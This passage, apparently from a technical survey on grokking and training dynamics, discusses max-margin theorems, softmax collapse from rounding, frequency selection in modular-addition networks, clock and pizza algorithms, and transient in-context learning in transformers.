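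Whether the change helps depends on the data. Lyu and colleagues trained a diagonal network on 256 points in 100,000 dimensions, where every feature was 1 or −1 and only three of them determined the label. Standard bounds guarantee that the solution with the largest $\ell_2$ margin generalises given on the order of $kd$ examples, where $k$ is the number of relevant features and $d$ the number of dimensions. For the largest $\ell_1$ margin, on the order of $k^2\log d$ examples are enough. Ignoring constants, these numbers are 300,000 and about 100, so 256 examples should be enough only for the late solution, which has the largest $\ell_1$ margin. The network quickly fitted the training set but did badly on new points. Much later, its test accuracy rose sharply to 100 per cent.

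The parameters in this run started with a norm of 128, and the weight decay was 0.001. If $\alpha$ is the norm, the formula gives a time of about 4,850 for the change. But if $\alpha$ is the starting value of each of the 200,000 parameters, about 0.29, its logarithm is negative and the formula gives no usable time.

The second experiment reversed the result. Lyu and colleagues drew 32 points from a Gaussian distribution and split them into two classes with a gap of 25 between them along a random direction. Many features each contribute a little to that direction. Maximising the $\ell_2$ margin suits such data well, and the network soon reached 100 per cent accuracy on both the training and the test set. Maximising the $\ell_1$ margin suits it poorly, because it favours a boundary that relies on only a few features. With more training, test accuracy fell to nearly 50 per cent, no better than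 guessing, which Lyu and colleagues call *misgrokking*.

An endpoint analysis would have correctly predicted the solution each run was approaching. But in the second run, stopping before the network reached that solution would have given a better classifier.

### Modular addition and a multiplication table

Lyu and colleagues also trained a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons on addition modulo 97, using 40 per cent of the pairs. Training accuracy reached 100 per cent within about $10^6$ steps, but test accuracy stayed near chance until about $10^7$ steps, when it suddenly rose to 100 per cent. The learning rate was 0.002 and the weight decay $\lambda$ was $10^{-4}$, so $10^7$ steps correspond to a time of 20,000, or $2/\lambda$.

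The theorem doesn't cover this network, because ReLU is not smooth, but the delay changed in the predicted directions. Larger starting weights and weaker weight decay both lengthened it. Stronger weight decay made the jump happen earlier, but only up to a point, beyond which training accuracy eventually collapsed too.

A second theorem covers regression, where the early solution is the kernel model that fits the data with the smallest weights. Lyu and colleagues illustrate it with a model trained on 5 per cent of the entries in a 97 by 97 multiplication table. In the early phase, the model fits the training entries and predicts zero for the others. The late phase favours tables of low rank, and a multiplication table has rank 1 because each entry is a row number times a column number. The model fitted the training entries in about 10 steps, but the test loss fell only after about $10^6$.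 The formula gives 230,000 steps for these settings, which is fairly close for a result about infinitely large starting weights.

### Norm minimisation among the perfect fits

The theorem of Lyu and colleagues gives the solutions before and after the change, but not the path between them. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, described this path for a broad class of regression problems. They keep the starting point fixed and let $\lambda$ tend to zero. In the first phase, the network follows the path it would take without weight decay, until it reaches a set of solutions that no small change can improve, typically perfect fits. From a time of order $1/\lambda$, it drifts along this set, always in the direction that shortens the weight vector fastest:

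$$\frac{dw}{ds} = -P_w\,w, \qquad s = \lambda t,$$

where $P_w$ keeps only the part of a movement that runs along the set. The logarithm of $\alpha$ does not appear because the starting scale stays fixed.

The toy model from the introduction behaves this way, and the equation explains its slow drift towards $(1, 1)$. The model's penalty corresponds to $\lambda = 0.002$, so with a learning rate of 0.05, a time of $1/\lambda$ is 10,000 steps. The remaining distance halves about every 7,000 steps ($10{,}000 \times \log 2$).

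Boursier and colleagues tested the theory by training a model to recover a 20 by 20 table of rank 3 from half of its entries, with a weight decay of 0.001. By about training time 1, the model had fitted the visible entries with a solution of much higher rank. Test loss began to improve around time 100. By time 10,000, all but three of the solution's singular values, which measure the strength of its independent components, had shrunk towards zero, and the solution matched the true table.

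Unlike the result of Lyu and colleagues, this theorem does not need large starting weights or a homogeneous network, and it describes where training ends as well as an intermediate point. If the drift leads to a strict local minimum of the norm, training with small enough weight decay stays near that minimum. Like the earlier theorem, it guarantees only first-order conditions in general. It does not cover test performance, although networks with smaller weights often generalise better.

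The theorem does not cover classification of separable data, because without weight decay the weights grow forever, so there is no finite perfect fit to drift along. It therefore does not apply to the usual grokking experiments on modular addition with cross-entropy loss. Boursier and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### The same change without weight decay

The late phase can also occur without weight decay. In classification, the implicit bias of gradient descent can lead to a KKT point too, but as in logistic regression, this can take extremely long. Lyu and colleagues repeated their modular-addition run with $\lambda = 0$, dividing the learning rate by the loss at each step. Test accuracy rose from about zero to 100 per cent as time went from $10^{10^2}$ to $10^{10^4}$. Time here is the sum of the learning rates, not the number of steps, but it indicates how long ordinary gradient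 descent with a small constant learning rate would take. With weight decay, the change was complete by a time of about 20,000.

Noise can also drive a network from one perfect fit to another. Lyu and colleagues discuss a result by Zhiyuan Li and others about regression with diagonal networks, where training adds fresh noise to the label at every step. With a learning rate $\eta$, the network stays near its first perfect fit for much longer than $1/\eta$ steps. It then moves towards a sparse solution that generalises, over on the order of $1/\eta^2$ steps.

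In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) explain grokking without relying on weight decay. They argue that it happens when a network first fits its data with nearly fixed features and learns better features only later. This requires initial features that suit the task poorly, and a dataset large enough for the network to generalise eventually but not so large that training and test loss fall together.

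Kumar and colleagues' main example is a two-layer network that learns the square of one hidden combination of its inputs. The number of examples a kernel model needs for this task grows with the square of the number of input dimensions, while a network that learns features needs only about as many examples as there are dimensions. With a dataset between these sizes, the network grokked under plain gradient descent. The norm of its weights increased throughout, which is hard to reconcile with explanations that rely on shrinking weights. Multiplying the network's output by a larger constant, which keeps it in the kernel regime for longer, lengthened the delay before generalization, and a small constant removed it. They also made grokking disappear in the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues by changing only this constant.

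Boursier and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay. These results seem to contradict that, but the two papers describe different stages of training. Once gradient flow has converged to an exact fit, only a penalty or noise can change the network further. The networks of Kumar and colleagues had a low training loss when they began to learn features, but they had not converged, and the small remaining error was enough to keep changing them. The two situations can look alike on a training curve.

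In both the lazy-to-rich account of Kumar and colleagues and the theorem of Lyu and colleagues, a network leaves the kernel regime. The main difference is that Kumar and colleagues identify quantities that lengthen or shorten the delay in many kinds of network, while the theorem gives a time for the transition, but only for large starting weights and small weight decay.

### When rounding stops training

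All these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that rounding can stop a network long before it reaches the predicted limit.

The problem comes from the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum. In single precision (float32), adding a number much smaller than $10^{-7}$ to 1 leaves exactly 1. So once the right answer's score leads every wrong answer's by about 16, the wrong answers no longer change the computed sum, and the loss and the gradient on the right answer's score are both exactly zero. The lead needed is about 7 in half precision (float16) and about 36 in double precision (float64). Prieto and colleagues call this *softmax collapse*. The wrong answers' scores still receive small gradients, but setting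 only the right answer's gradient to zero by hand stopped generalisation in much the same way.

They trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. On the larger training sets, test accuracy began to rise but stopped when softmax collapse set in. Collapse happened earlier in single precision than in double precision. When the networks were trained on 40 per cent of the pairs, it happened before test accuracy had improved at all. A researcher who saw only the end of that run would conclude that the network had settled on memorisation, when rounding errors had stopped its training.

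This may help explain why Power and colleagues saw grokking without weight decay while Nanda and colleagues did not. Nanda and colleagues trained on a smaller share of the table, and rounding interferes sooner when the training set is smaller.

To avoid the problem, Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly for positive scores. Networks then grokked without weight decay, even as their weights grew. But this function also changes the loss, and proofs that gradient descent tends toward the max-margin solution rely on the exponential. The comparison between levels of precision is therefore better evidence that rounding was the obstacle.

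They also asked why the scores become so large. As in logistic regression, a network that gets every training example right can lower the loss further just by scaling up its weights. In their networks, the updates soon did mostly this, particularly in the last layer. When they removed the scaling part of each update, a transformer learned subtraction modulo 113 without a memorising phase and reached full test accuracy within 400 steps. The direction that the weights approach in the limit was still worth reaching, but ordinary training mostly made the weights larger instead of turning them towards it.

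Weight decay counteracts this growth, and Prieto and colleagues consider this its main role in grokking. In the one-example network above, a weight decay of 0.001 eventually holds the score at about 8, well within the range of single precision. Prieto and colleagues' view is compatible with Lyu and colleagues' account, since the same penalty can both keep the arithmetic working and move the network out of the kernel regime.

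Rounding can also make training unstable. In 2022, Vimal Thilak and others described "slingshots", sudden spikes in the loss late in training, and linked them to grokking without weight decay. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) traces the spikes to rounding in the cross-entropy loss. The spikes disappeared when only the scores and the loss were computed in double precision. Prieto and colleagues suggest that slingshots may sometimes help a network recover from complete softmax collapse, which would explain why they can precede generalisation. Slingshots can't be necessary for grokking in general, because they occur with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, and Kumar and colleagues observed grokking with plain gradient descent.

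### Losing the solution again

A network that has grokked may also stop generalising if training continues. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) trained a three-layer network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for $10^7$ steps, without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked at around $10^6$ steps and then fell to about 50 per cent, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this *anti-grokking*. The training data stayed the same, unlike in the *ungrokking* experiments of Varma and colleagues.

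Softmax collapse cannot be the cause, because the network used the squared error and double precision. With a weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy dropped slightly from its peak and then held steady. The optimiser, Adam, may be partly responsible. It divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so it can keep making sizeable steps when the gradient is tiny, where plain gradient descent would almost stop. The weights did keep growing throughout the run, but Prakash and Martin did not test this explanation.

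They propose a warning sign that requires no test data. They shuffle the entries of a weight matrix and look for unusually large values in its spectrum, which they call correlation traps. In the first layer, the average number of traps rose from 1 at peak accuracy to 7.5 after the collapse. But the run with weight decay also developed traps, two in the first layer and one in the second, without a comparable loss of accuracy. The traps may help with monitoring, but their presence alone does not show that a network has stopped generalising.

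*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) reports a similar collapse in a transformer trained on modular addition. The paper describes test accuracy in both tasks as falling "back to chance", which overstates the fall for the digits, where chance is 10 per cent. The evidence so far comes from two small tasks, and few grokking experiments have run long enough without weight decay to show how common the collapse is.

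## Repeated runs: when the same task yields different mechanisms

An endpoint analysis assumes that a second run on the same task would end with the same mechanism. Nanda and colleagues trained five networks on modular addition, and all five learned to add using waves, but each used its own set of three to five frequencies. Whether the networks share one mechanism depends on whether the choice of frequencies counts as part of the mechanism.

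### Three kinds of dependence

Two trained networks can differ for separate reasons. The random seed sets the starting weights, and often the choice of training examples too, so different seeds may lead to different solutions. An earlier phase of a run can also affect the final network. For example, networks that had learned the whole addition table kept most of it when later trained on sets too small to learn it from. Two checkpoints of a single run can also differ because one comes from earlier in training.

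As with Saphra's text classifiers, we cannot separate these causes by looking only at the final networks. We have to train for longer, or change something mid-run and see whether the effect lasts. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, did this with the task of combining shuffles of five objects. They trained twenty networks on 40 per cent of the 14,400 pairs. In this task, irreducible representations take the place of frequencies, and there are only seven.

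The seed hardly changed the solution, though it had a large effect on how long the networks took to learn it. Test accuracy reached 95 per cent anywhere between step 27,600 and step 160,500, but the same representation became dominant in all twenty networks. The solution depended much more on when training stopped. At step 10,000, 96 per cent of the structured part of the scores typically came from a representation that encodes only whether a shuffle is even or odd. A network using only this representation can get at most one pair in sixty right.

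Jeong and colleagues tested the effect of an earlier phase by interrupting five runs at step 5,000, rotating the embeddings towards the final solution and letting training continue. The delay became about 2.2 times shorter. When they rotated the embeddings the other way, training undid the change within 1,400 steps and the delay did not increase.

Twenty identical outcomes don't prove that the solution is unique. Two representations tie for the smallest that can solve the task, but the network usually learns the same one. With random starting weights, each accounts for about 13.3 per cent of the embedding. When Jeong and colleagues changed the starting weights to raise the other representation's share to 15 per cent, the network learned it in three runs out of ten, and at 18 per cent it did so in all ten. They do not know why the network favours one representation by default.

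### All the frequencies or a handful

Morwani and colleagues proved that a max-margin network for modular addition contains every frequency, and their trained networks did too. Transformers use far fewer, and Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, found similarly few frequencies in networks without attention, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each.

| Network | Input | Modulus | Frequencies available | Frequencies used |
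|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, Morwani and colleagues | bare labels | 71 | 35 | 35 |
| One hidden layer, He and colleagues | bare labels | 23 | 11 | 11 |
| Two hidden layers, Ding and colleagues | trained embedding | 59 | 29 | 3–5 |
| One-layer transformer, Nanda and colleagues | trained embedding | 113 | 56 | 3–5 |

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that a network with one hidden layer learns all the frequencies when it receives the numbers as bare labels. Adding either another hidden layer or a trained embedding reduces these to a handful, a number that grows only logarithmically with the modulus. The researchers write that they do not know why.

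A shortage of neurons can't be the whole reason, because the theorem requires 448 neurons for a modulus of 113 and the transformer had 512. The size of the embedding does matter, since more frequencies survived when Ding and colleagues increased it from 16 to 128 values per number.

The theorem also measures parameter size by an unusual norm, but the bare-label networks of McCracken and colleagues learned every frequency with an ordinary squared penalty. The norm may still matter when the embedding is trained. The hidden neurons then receive the product of two trained tables, and the smallest squared penalty for a given product is proportional to the sum of the product's singular values. Spreading a product of the same overall size over 35 frequencies instead of 5 raises this sum by a factor of about 2.6, whereas with bare labels it doesn't increase the penalty. If this effect is strong enough,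 the optimum for such a network has only a few frequencies, and the transformer may be closer to its own optimum than the theorem suggests. This is only a conjecture, and it doesn't explain why a larger embedding keeps more frequencies.

Longer training would probably not bring the missing frequencies back. In Ding and colleagues' runs, the losing frequencies quickly decayed to almost nothing. Weight decay seems to be responsible, because all the frequencies survived without it, although the network then failed to generalise. As they increased weight decay from zero, gradually fewer frequencies survived. The max-margin theorem describes the opposite limit, in which the penalty approaches zero.

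A handful of frequencies is enough to add reliably. McCracken and colleagues model the score of each answer as a sum of $m$ waves of equal strength, with frequencies drawn at random. If

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1},$$

then with probability at least $\rho$ the right answer leads every wrong one by more than a fraction $\delta$ of its own score. Here $n$ is the modulus. For $n = 113$, six frequencies give a 90 per cent chance of a lead of at least a tenth. For a modulus ten times as large, eight are enough.

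This shows that a small number of frequencies works, but not that training should prefer it. More frequencies would still give a larger margin. He et al. confirmed that, for a fixed number of neurons, networks with all the frequencies had the largest gap between right and wrong answers.

### Which frequencies survive

When the modulus is prime, the task alone cannot be used to predict which frequencies a network will learn. Multiplying every number by 2 keeps all the sums correct but turns each frequency into a different one, and the right multiplier can turn any frequency into any other. All frequencies are therefore equivalent for the task, and which ones a network learns depends only on chance. With a modulus of 113, there are 3.8 million possible sets of five frequencies.

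Ding and colleagues tested whether a network's random starting weights influence which frequencies survive training. They fixed ten random starting embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, varying the rest of the network and the choice of training examples. The stronger a frequency was in the starting embedding, the more often it survived, with a correlation of 0.85. To check that strength was the cause, they scaled an arbitrary frequency up or down before training. It almost always survived when it was much stronger than the others, and rarely when it was much weaker.

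Frequencies that grew faster, or shrank more slowly, in the first few steps also survived more often. A linear classifier using the initial strength and this early change predicted survival with 83.8 per cent accuracy. But with three to five survivors out of 29, predicting that no frequency survives would be right 83 to 90 per cent of the time, so the classifier's accuracy means little unless the data were balanced.

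In another test, Ding and colleagues made two frequencies strong and set all the others to almost zero. The strongest always survived, but some runs revived one of the near-zero frequencies instead of keeping the second strongest. The starting embedding therefore influences which frequencies survive but doesn't fully determine them.

He and colleagues also found that initial advantages decide which frequency wins, yet their networks kept every frequency. This may be because the frequencies compete separately within each neuron. Each neuron in their network has its own weights for the bare labels, so a frequency that loses in one neuron can win in another. When all the neurons share a trained embedding instead, a frequency that disappears from it is lost to the whole network.

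In a trained network's embedding, the numbers form a circle at each surviving frequency. Ding and colleagues also removed all but a few of these circles. With one circle the network could not do the task, with two its loss was still high, and with three its loss was close to zero. So the frequencies compete for a place in the embedding, but the network needs several of them to get the sums right.

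### The clock and the pizza

Networks that use the same frequencies may still combine them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) described two ways of adding on a circle. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with constant attention, in which the network cannot adjust how much weight each input gets.

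Both algorithms start by placing the numbers on a circle, so that $a$ becomes the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ for frequency $k$ and modulus $p$. The *clock* algorithm is the rotation that Nanda and colleagues found. It multiplies the coordinates of the two points to get $\cos w(a+b)$ and $\sin w(a+b)$, and then gives each answer $c$ the score

$$\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The *pizza* algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points instead, which requires only addition. The midpoint is

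$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line it is on, like finding the right slice of a pizza. To do this, it doubles the midpoint's angle, using the approximation $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$. ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values. The score is then approximately

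$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The extra factor makes the pizza algorithm less reliable for some pairs than for others. On a clock face, 12 + 1 and 10 + 3 both make 1. The clock algorithm gives the right answer a score of 1 for both pairs, while the pizza algorithm gives it 0.97 for the first and 0.26 for the second, because 10 and 3 are almost opposite each other. If two numbers are exactly opposite, such as 1 and 7, their midpoint is the centre of the clock and every answer scores zero. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is odd, but with a modulus of 59 the factor can still be as low as 0.027.

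Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to tell the algorithms apart. The first, *gradient symmetricity*, compares how small changes to the embeddings of $a$ and $b$ affect the score. The two effects are the same in the pizza algorithm, where only the midpoint matters, but generally differ in the clock algorithm, where the effect of each input depends on the other. The average cosine similarity between the two gradients was 99 per cent with constant attention and 33 per cent with ordinary attention.

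The second, *distance irrelevance*, is

$$q = \frac{\text{average spread of the right answer's score among pairs with the same } a-b}{\text{spread of the right answer's score over all pairs}}.$$

If the score depends only on $a-b$, as in the pizza, $q$ is zero. The network with constant attention had a $q$ of 0.17, and the one with ordinary attention had a $q$ of 0.85. Zhong and colleagues also isolated each circle in the constant-attention network in turn by removing the others. The pizza formula then explained 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75 per cent.

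A pizza network makes up for its weak pairs by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one need not be opposite on another. The constant-attention network got 33 per cent of the sums right with one circle and 91 per cent with three. Each of the three main circles also had a companion at twice the frequency, on which nearly opposite numbers lie next to each other. These companions contributed little to the final predictions. Zhong and colleagues suspect that they formed early to cover the weak pairs, and that weight decay later made the network stop relying on them. If so, they are a remnant of an earlier phase of training that an analysis of the optimum would miss. The evidence comes from the finished network, though, so testing the idea would require earlier checkpoints.

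Zhong and colleagues tested what decides between the two algorithms by blending constant and ordinary attention in proportions $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ increased, the trained networks switched from the pizza to the clock. In wider networks, the switch came at a higher $\alpha$. They attribute this to extra width making the linear layers more powerful, while each attention weight remains a single number. Some networks fell in between, perhaps because they used the clock on some circles and the pizza on others.

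Changing $\alpha$ or the width changes the architecture, and so may change the optimum. The switch alone is therefore not evidence of path dependence, and it could be compatible with an endpoint analysis that treats each architecture separately. The max-margin theorem cannot predict the switch, because it covers neither attention nor trained embeddings.

The difference between clock and pizza also matters more because these networks use so few frequencies. For a prime modulus, changing $a-b$ from one non-zero value to another only shuffles the pizza's extra factors among the frequencies, so a pizza network that used every frequency equally would give the right answer the same score for every pair with $a \neq b$.

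Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that got every validation sum right had circular embeddings by Zhong and colleagues' strict test. For two to four layers, the share was between 6 and 12 per cent. The rest formed lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not analyse in detail. Some of these networks may still use waves, because the test checks for a single frequency in each principal component, the directions along which the embedding varies most, and Ding and colleagues show that these directions match the circles only loosely. But until someone has analysed these networks, the clock and the pizza are known to account for only a minority of the successful runs.

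### Two readings of the same kind of network

Apparent variety can also come from how researchers interpret the networks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai and others) concluded that networks combine shuffles by multiplying matrices. As Morwani and colleagues describe it, the network maps $a$ and $b$ to matrices $R(a)$ and $R(b)$ from an irreducible representation, then scores each answer $c$ by the trace of $R(a)R(b)R(c^{-1})$, which is largest when $c$ is the right answer. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reported a different algorithm in networks with one hidden layer that had learned the same task for shuffles of five and six objects.

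They found that these networks use subgroups. The shuffles of five objects that leave the last object in place form a subgroup of 24. The full set of 120 shuffles divides into five sets of that size, called cosets, according to where the last object goes. Suppose one shuffle moves the last object to position 3, and the next moves whatever is in position 3 to position 1. The combined shuffle moves the last object to position 1, which leaves 24 possible answers. Similar facts about other objects reduce these to 6, then 2, then 1.

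A list of weights that depends only on where the last object goes is a constant plus a part that lies entirely within one four-dimensional irreducible representation. A network that works with these cosets will therefore have weights from a single representation, just as one that multiplies matrices would. Finding such weights supports both accounts, so distinguishing them requires examining the later computation.

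McCracken and colleagues write that Stander and colleagues refuted the matrix account, while Jeong and colleagues say that a 2025 paper by Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and others reconciled it with the coset account. In Jeong and colleagues' own networks, the representation that the coset circuit uses always won. It typically made up 90 per cent of the embedding after training, though in eight of the twenty networks its share was only 33 to 58 per cent, and those networks still generalised fully.

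The max-margin theorem for this task requires all six non-trivial representations, but here too a network with a trained embedding concentrates on fewer. Jeong and colleagues narrowed the likely outcome to two candidates before training by looking for the smallest representation that can distinguish all the shuffles, rather than the largest margin.

### One algorithm after all?

McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock, pizza and coset circuits are versions of one abstract algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. This theorem lets one recover a number from its remainders. For example, if a whole number below 15 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8. Each remainder restricts the answer to a coset, and only one whole number below 15 belongs to both cosets.

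A prime modulus has no such cosets, so McCracken and colleagues define approximate ones. For example, with modulus 67 and frequency 11, the neighbours of 0 on the circle for that frequency are 6 and 61, followed by 12 and 55. A neuron that responds positively within a quarter turn of 0 picks out 33 numbers close together on this circle. Neurons with other frequencies pick out other sets, and adding their outputs singles out the answer.

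McCracken and colleagues tested this by training ordinary networks and both kinds of transformer, with one to four layers and many settings. In the first layer, almost every neuron followed a single wave, and neurons from clock and pizza networks looked alike once the numbers were relabelled. In the ordinary networks, replacing the input to every neuron with fitted waves kept accuracy at 100 per cent. Later layers of transformers also needed waves in $a+b$. With a modulus of 66, the networks tended to use frequencies that divide the modulus, for which exact cosets exist.

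The claim covers the kind of feature, the rough number of frequencies in networks with depth or a trained embedding, and the idea of combining many partial answers. It does not cover which frequencies a network uses or whether it multiplies its inputs or averages them. McCracken and colleagues omit these details deliberately, and they compare this to saying that two programs use the same search algorithm even though they store their data differently. But two such programs return the same results, whereas a pizza with few circles, unlike a clock, gives uncertain answers when its inputs are nearly opposite.

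The definition of an approximate coset also sets no useful upper limit on the size of the set, which could even include every number. Most of the claim's content therefore comes from the finding that neurons follow waves. The extension to other groups is a conjecture based on the coset interpretation of shuffles, and McCracken and colleagues tested no groups other than modular addition.

Their finding about waves still supports an endpoint analysis. The max-margin proof predicts that each neuron has a single frequency, and this holds approximately, at least in the first layer, even in networks far outside the proof's assumptions. The proof therefore gives good reason to look for waves in a new transformer that has learned to add. But someone who wanted to disable the addition would have to measure which frequencies to remove, and someone who wanted to predict which sums the network is likely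 to get wrong would have to find out whether it uses the clock or the pizza algorithm.

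## Image labelling: in-context learning that appears and then fades

In modular addition, networks memorised first and learned the general method later. Transformers that learn to label images can do the reverse, starting with in-context learning (ICL), which also works for characters they have never seen, and later shifting to in-weights learning (IWL).

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) designed the task so that either method would work. Each input consists of eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image, the query, which the network has to label. The images come from Omniglot, which has 20 drawings of each of 1,623 characters from many alphabets. Each character's label is a number that stays the same throughout training. In a "bursty" input, three of the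 eight images show the same character as the query. The network can copy the label of these images (ICL) or ignore them and recall the label from training (IWL). A second character also appears three times, so copying the most frequent label is not enough.

Both methods give the right answer during training, so Chan and colleagues needed tests that distinguish them. For the ICL test, they took two characters the network had never seen and gave them the labels 0 and 1 at random in each input. For the IWL test, they used familiar characters with their usual labels but left the query's character out of the context.

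Chan and colleagues' 12-layer transformers learned in context when the training data were bursty and contained many characters, each rare. More variation among the drawings of a character also helped. Recurrent networks, an older architecture without attention, never learned in context on the same data. These conclusions come from runs of about 500,000 steps. Chan and colleagues noticed that some networks drifted from in-context learning towards in-weights learning, but they saw no sign of this with the burstiest data.

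### Training a hundred times longer

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, repeated the experiment with only bursty inputs, the setting that had most favoured ICL, and trained for up to 50 million steps. Accuracy on the ICL test peaked some time after step 500,000, then declined until the ability had disappeared. Accuracy on the IWL test slowly rose, and the training loss kept falling throughout, so the loss curve did not reveal that the network was losing an ability.

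The network almost never saw the same input twice, because the images can be combined in more than $10^{27}$ ways. But there were only 32,000 images, so over 50 million steps, with 32 inputs per step, each image was the query about 50,000 times. A network can therefore have plenty of opportunity to memorise even in a single pass through its data.

Singh and colleagues then varied the network and the data:

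| Change | Effect on in-context learning |
|---|---|
| More layers | No consistent effect; the peak was lower with 18 layers than with 12 |
| Wider layers | Higher peak, slower decline |
| More characters (up to 12,800) | Higher peak, slower decline |
| More drawings per character (10 to 20) | Higher peak, faster decline |
| Character frequencies about as uneven as those of words | Much later peak, slow decline |
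| Even more uneven frequencies | ICL never formed |
| Token vectors from LLaMA language models instead of images | Lower peak, earlier decline |

The last row covers eight datasets built from the tables in which four LLaMA models store a vector for each token (a piece of text). In-context learning failed to form from at least one random start, but whenever it did, it later faded.

Chan and colleagues also found in 2022 that uneven frequencies allowed one network to learn common characters in its weights while still learning rare ones in context. They measured this between steps 400,000 and 500,000. The longer runs suggest that uneven frequencies mainly postpone the decline of ICL. If so, whether the network showed both kinds of learning may have depended on when training stopped.

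A penalty on the squared weights had a stronger effect. At moderate strengths, ICL no longer declined within the length of the runs, and Singh and colleagues infer that ICL needs smaller weights than IWL. If so, adding the penalty changes the optimum from one that uses the weights to one that uses the context, so an endpoint analysis has to specify whether its objective includes the penalty. Above a strength of $10^{-4}$, ICL faded again, and the network did badly on the IWL test too. Penalising the attention layers alone did not stop ICL from fading, but penalising the image encoder or the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) between the attention layers made it fade less. Earlier research had located stored associations in the MLPs, so this is fairly good evidence that ICL and IWL compete.

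In-weights learning can replace in-context learning even when both get every training answer right. Singh and colleagues suggest this happens because attention never falls entirely on the matching image, so the copied label is always mixed with a little of the other labels. As in logistic regression, the loss approaches zero without reaching it, and even a slight difference in confidence can matter in a long enough run.

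### Four tests on a smaller network

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the rise and fall in a network small enough to analyse part by part. It had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLPs. A separate pretrained network turned the images into vectors. They rotated and mirrored the Omniglot characters to obtain 12,800 for training. Each input contained two labelled images and a query, and one of the labelled images always showed the same character as the query.

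They found that the network's final method was a hybrid, which they call context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), rather than IWL. The network recalls from its weights which label belongs to the query, but it can give that label only if the label appears somewhere in the input. They established this with four tests. In the examples below, the query is character A, and the network has learned the labels A = 24, B = 25, C = 31 and D = 47. Each of the last three columns gives the expected accuracy of a network that uses only one method.

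| Test | Context | ICL | IWL | CIWL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | A = 0, B = 1 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| IWL | C = 31, D = 47 | about 0% | 100% | about 0% |
| CIWL | C = 24, D = 47 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Flip | A = 25, B = 24 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The network chooses from all 12,800 labels in the IWL test, but only from the two labels in the context in the other tests. A network that passes the CIWL test but fails the IWL test must need to see the right label in the context. By the end of training, the network scored 98.7 per cent on the CIWL test. Even in a run 16 times as long, it scored only 0.08 per cent on the IWL test, where guessing would give 0.008 per cent. This is probably because the right label was always in the context during training, and choosing between two labels is much easier than choosing among 12,800.

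ICL and CIWL coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training inputs. The Flip test shows which of them determined the answer. ICL dominated at first, the two were later evenly matched, and eventually CIWL took over. The conclusion a researcher would draw therefore depends on when training stopped:

| Network | Training stops after | Conclusion the checkpoint would support |
|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | 500,000 steps | Bursty data make a transformer learn in context |
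| 12 layers | 50 million steps | Bursty data make a transformer rely on its weights |
| 2 layers | about 3 million inputs | The network mainly copies the label of the matching image |
| 2 layers | between 3 and 20 million inputs | The network uses both methods |
| 2 layers | well over 20 million inputs | The network recalls the label and looks for it in the context |

The first two conclusions contradict each other, although the task, data and architecture are the same. Each would accurately describe its own checkpoint but would be unsound as a general claim about the effects of bursty data.

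### A change in the first layer

During the ICL phase, the second-layer heads act as induction heads. They can find the label that followed the matching image because, at each label's position, first-layer heads attend to the preceding image and copy information about it.

In the CIWL phase, the second layer still finds a label and copies it, but the first-layer heads now attend to the label itself instead of the image before it. The second layer therefore matches the query to the label's own identity. Singh and colleagues believe that the first layer learns to turn each label into something like a typical image of its character, but they could not verify this directly.

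They tested the account by combining layers from different checkpoints. First, they gave every checkpoint the second layer from the end of training. Apart from an initial flat stretch, the combined networks behaved like the originals, including the rise and fall of ICL. So a second layer from a finished CIWL network can perform ICL if paired with an early first layer. Next, they froze the first layer at a chosen checkpoint and let the second layer develop as it had in the original run. The network's behaviour hardly changed after that point.

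Someone who studied only the second layer on ordinary inputs would see heads that attend to the right label and copy it, and could easily mistake this for ICL long after ICL had faded. A theoretical account of the simplest CIWL network could also mislead, because one layer is enough for CIWL, but in the trained two-layer network the second layer depends heavily on the first. Removing the first layer's influence on where the second layer attends (on its "keys") reduced accuracy on the CIWL test from 98.7 to 57.5 per cent, not far above chance.

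### How one method helps the other to form

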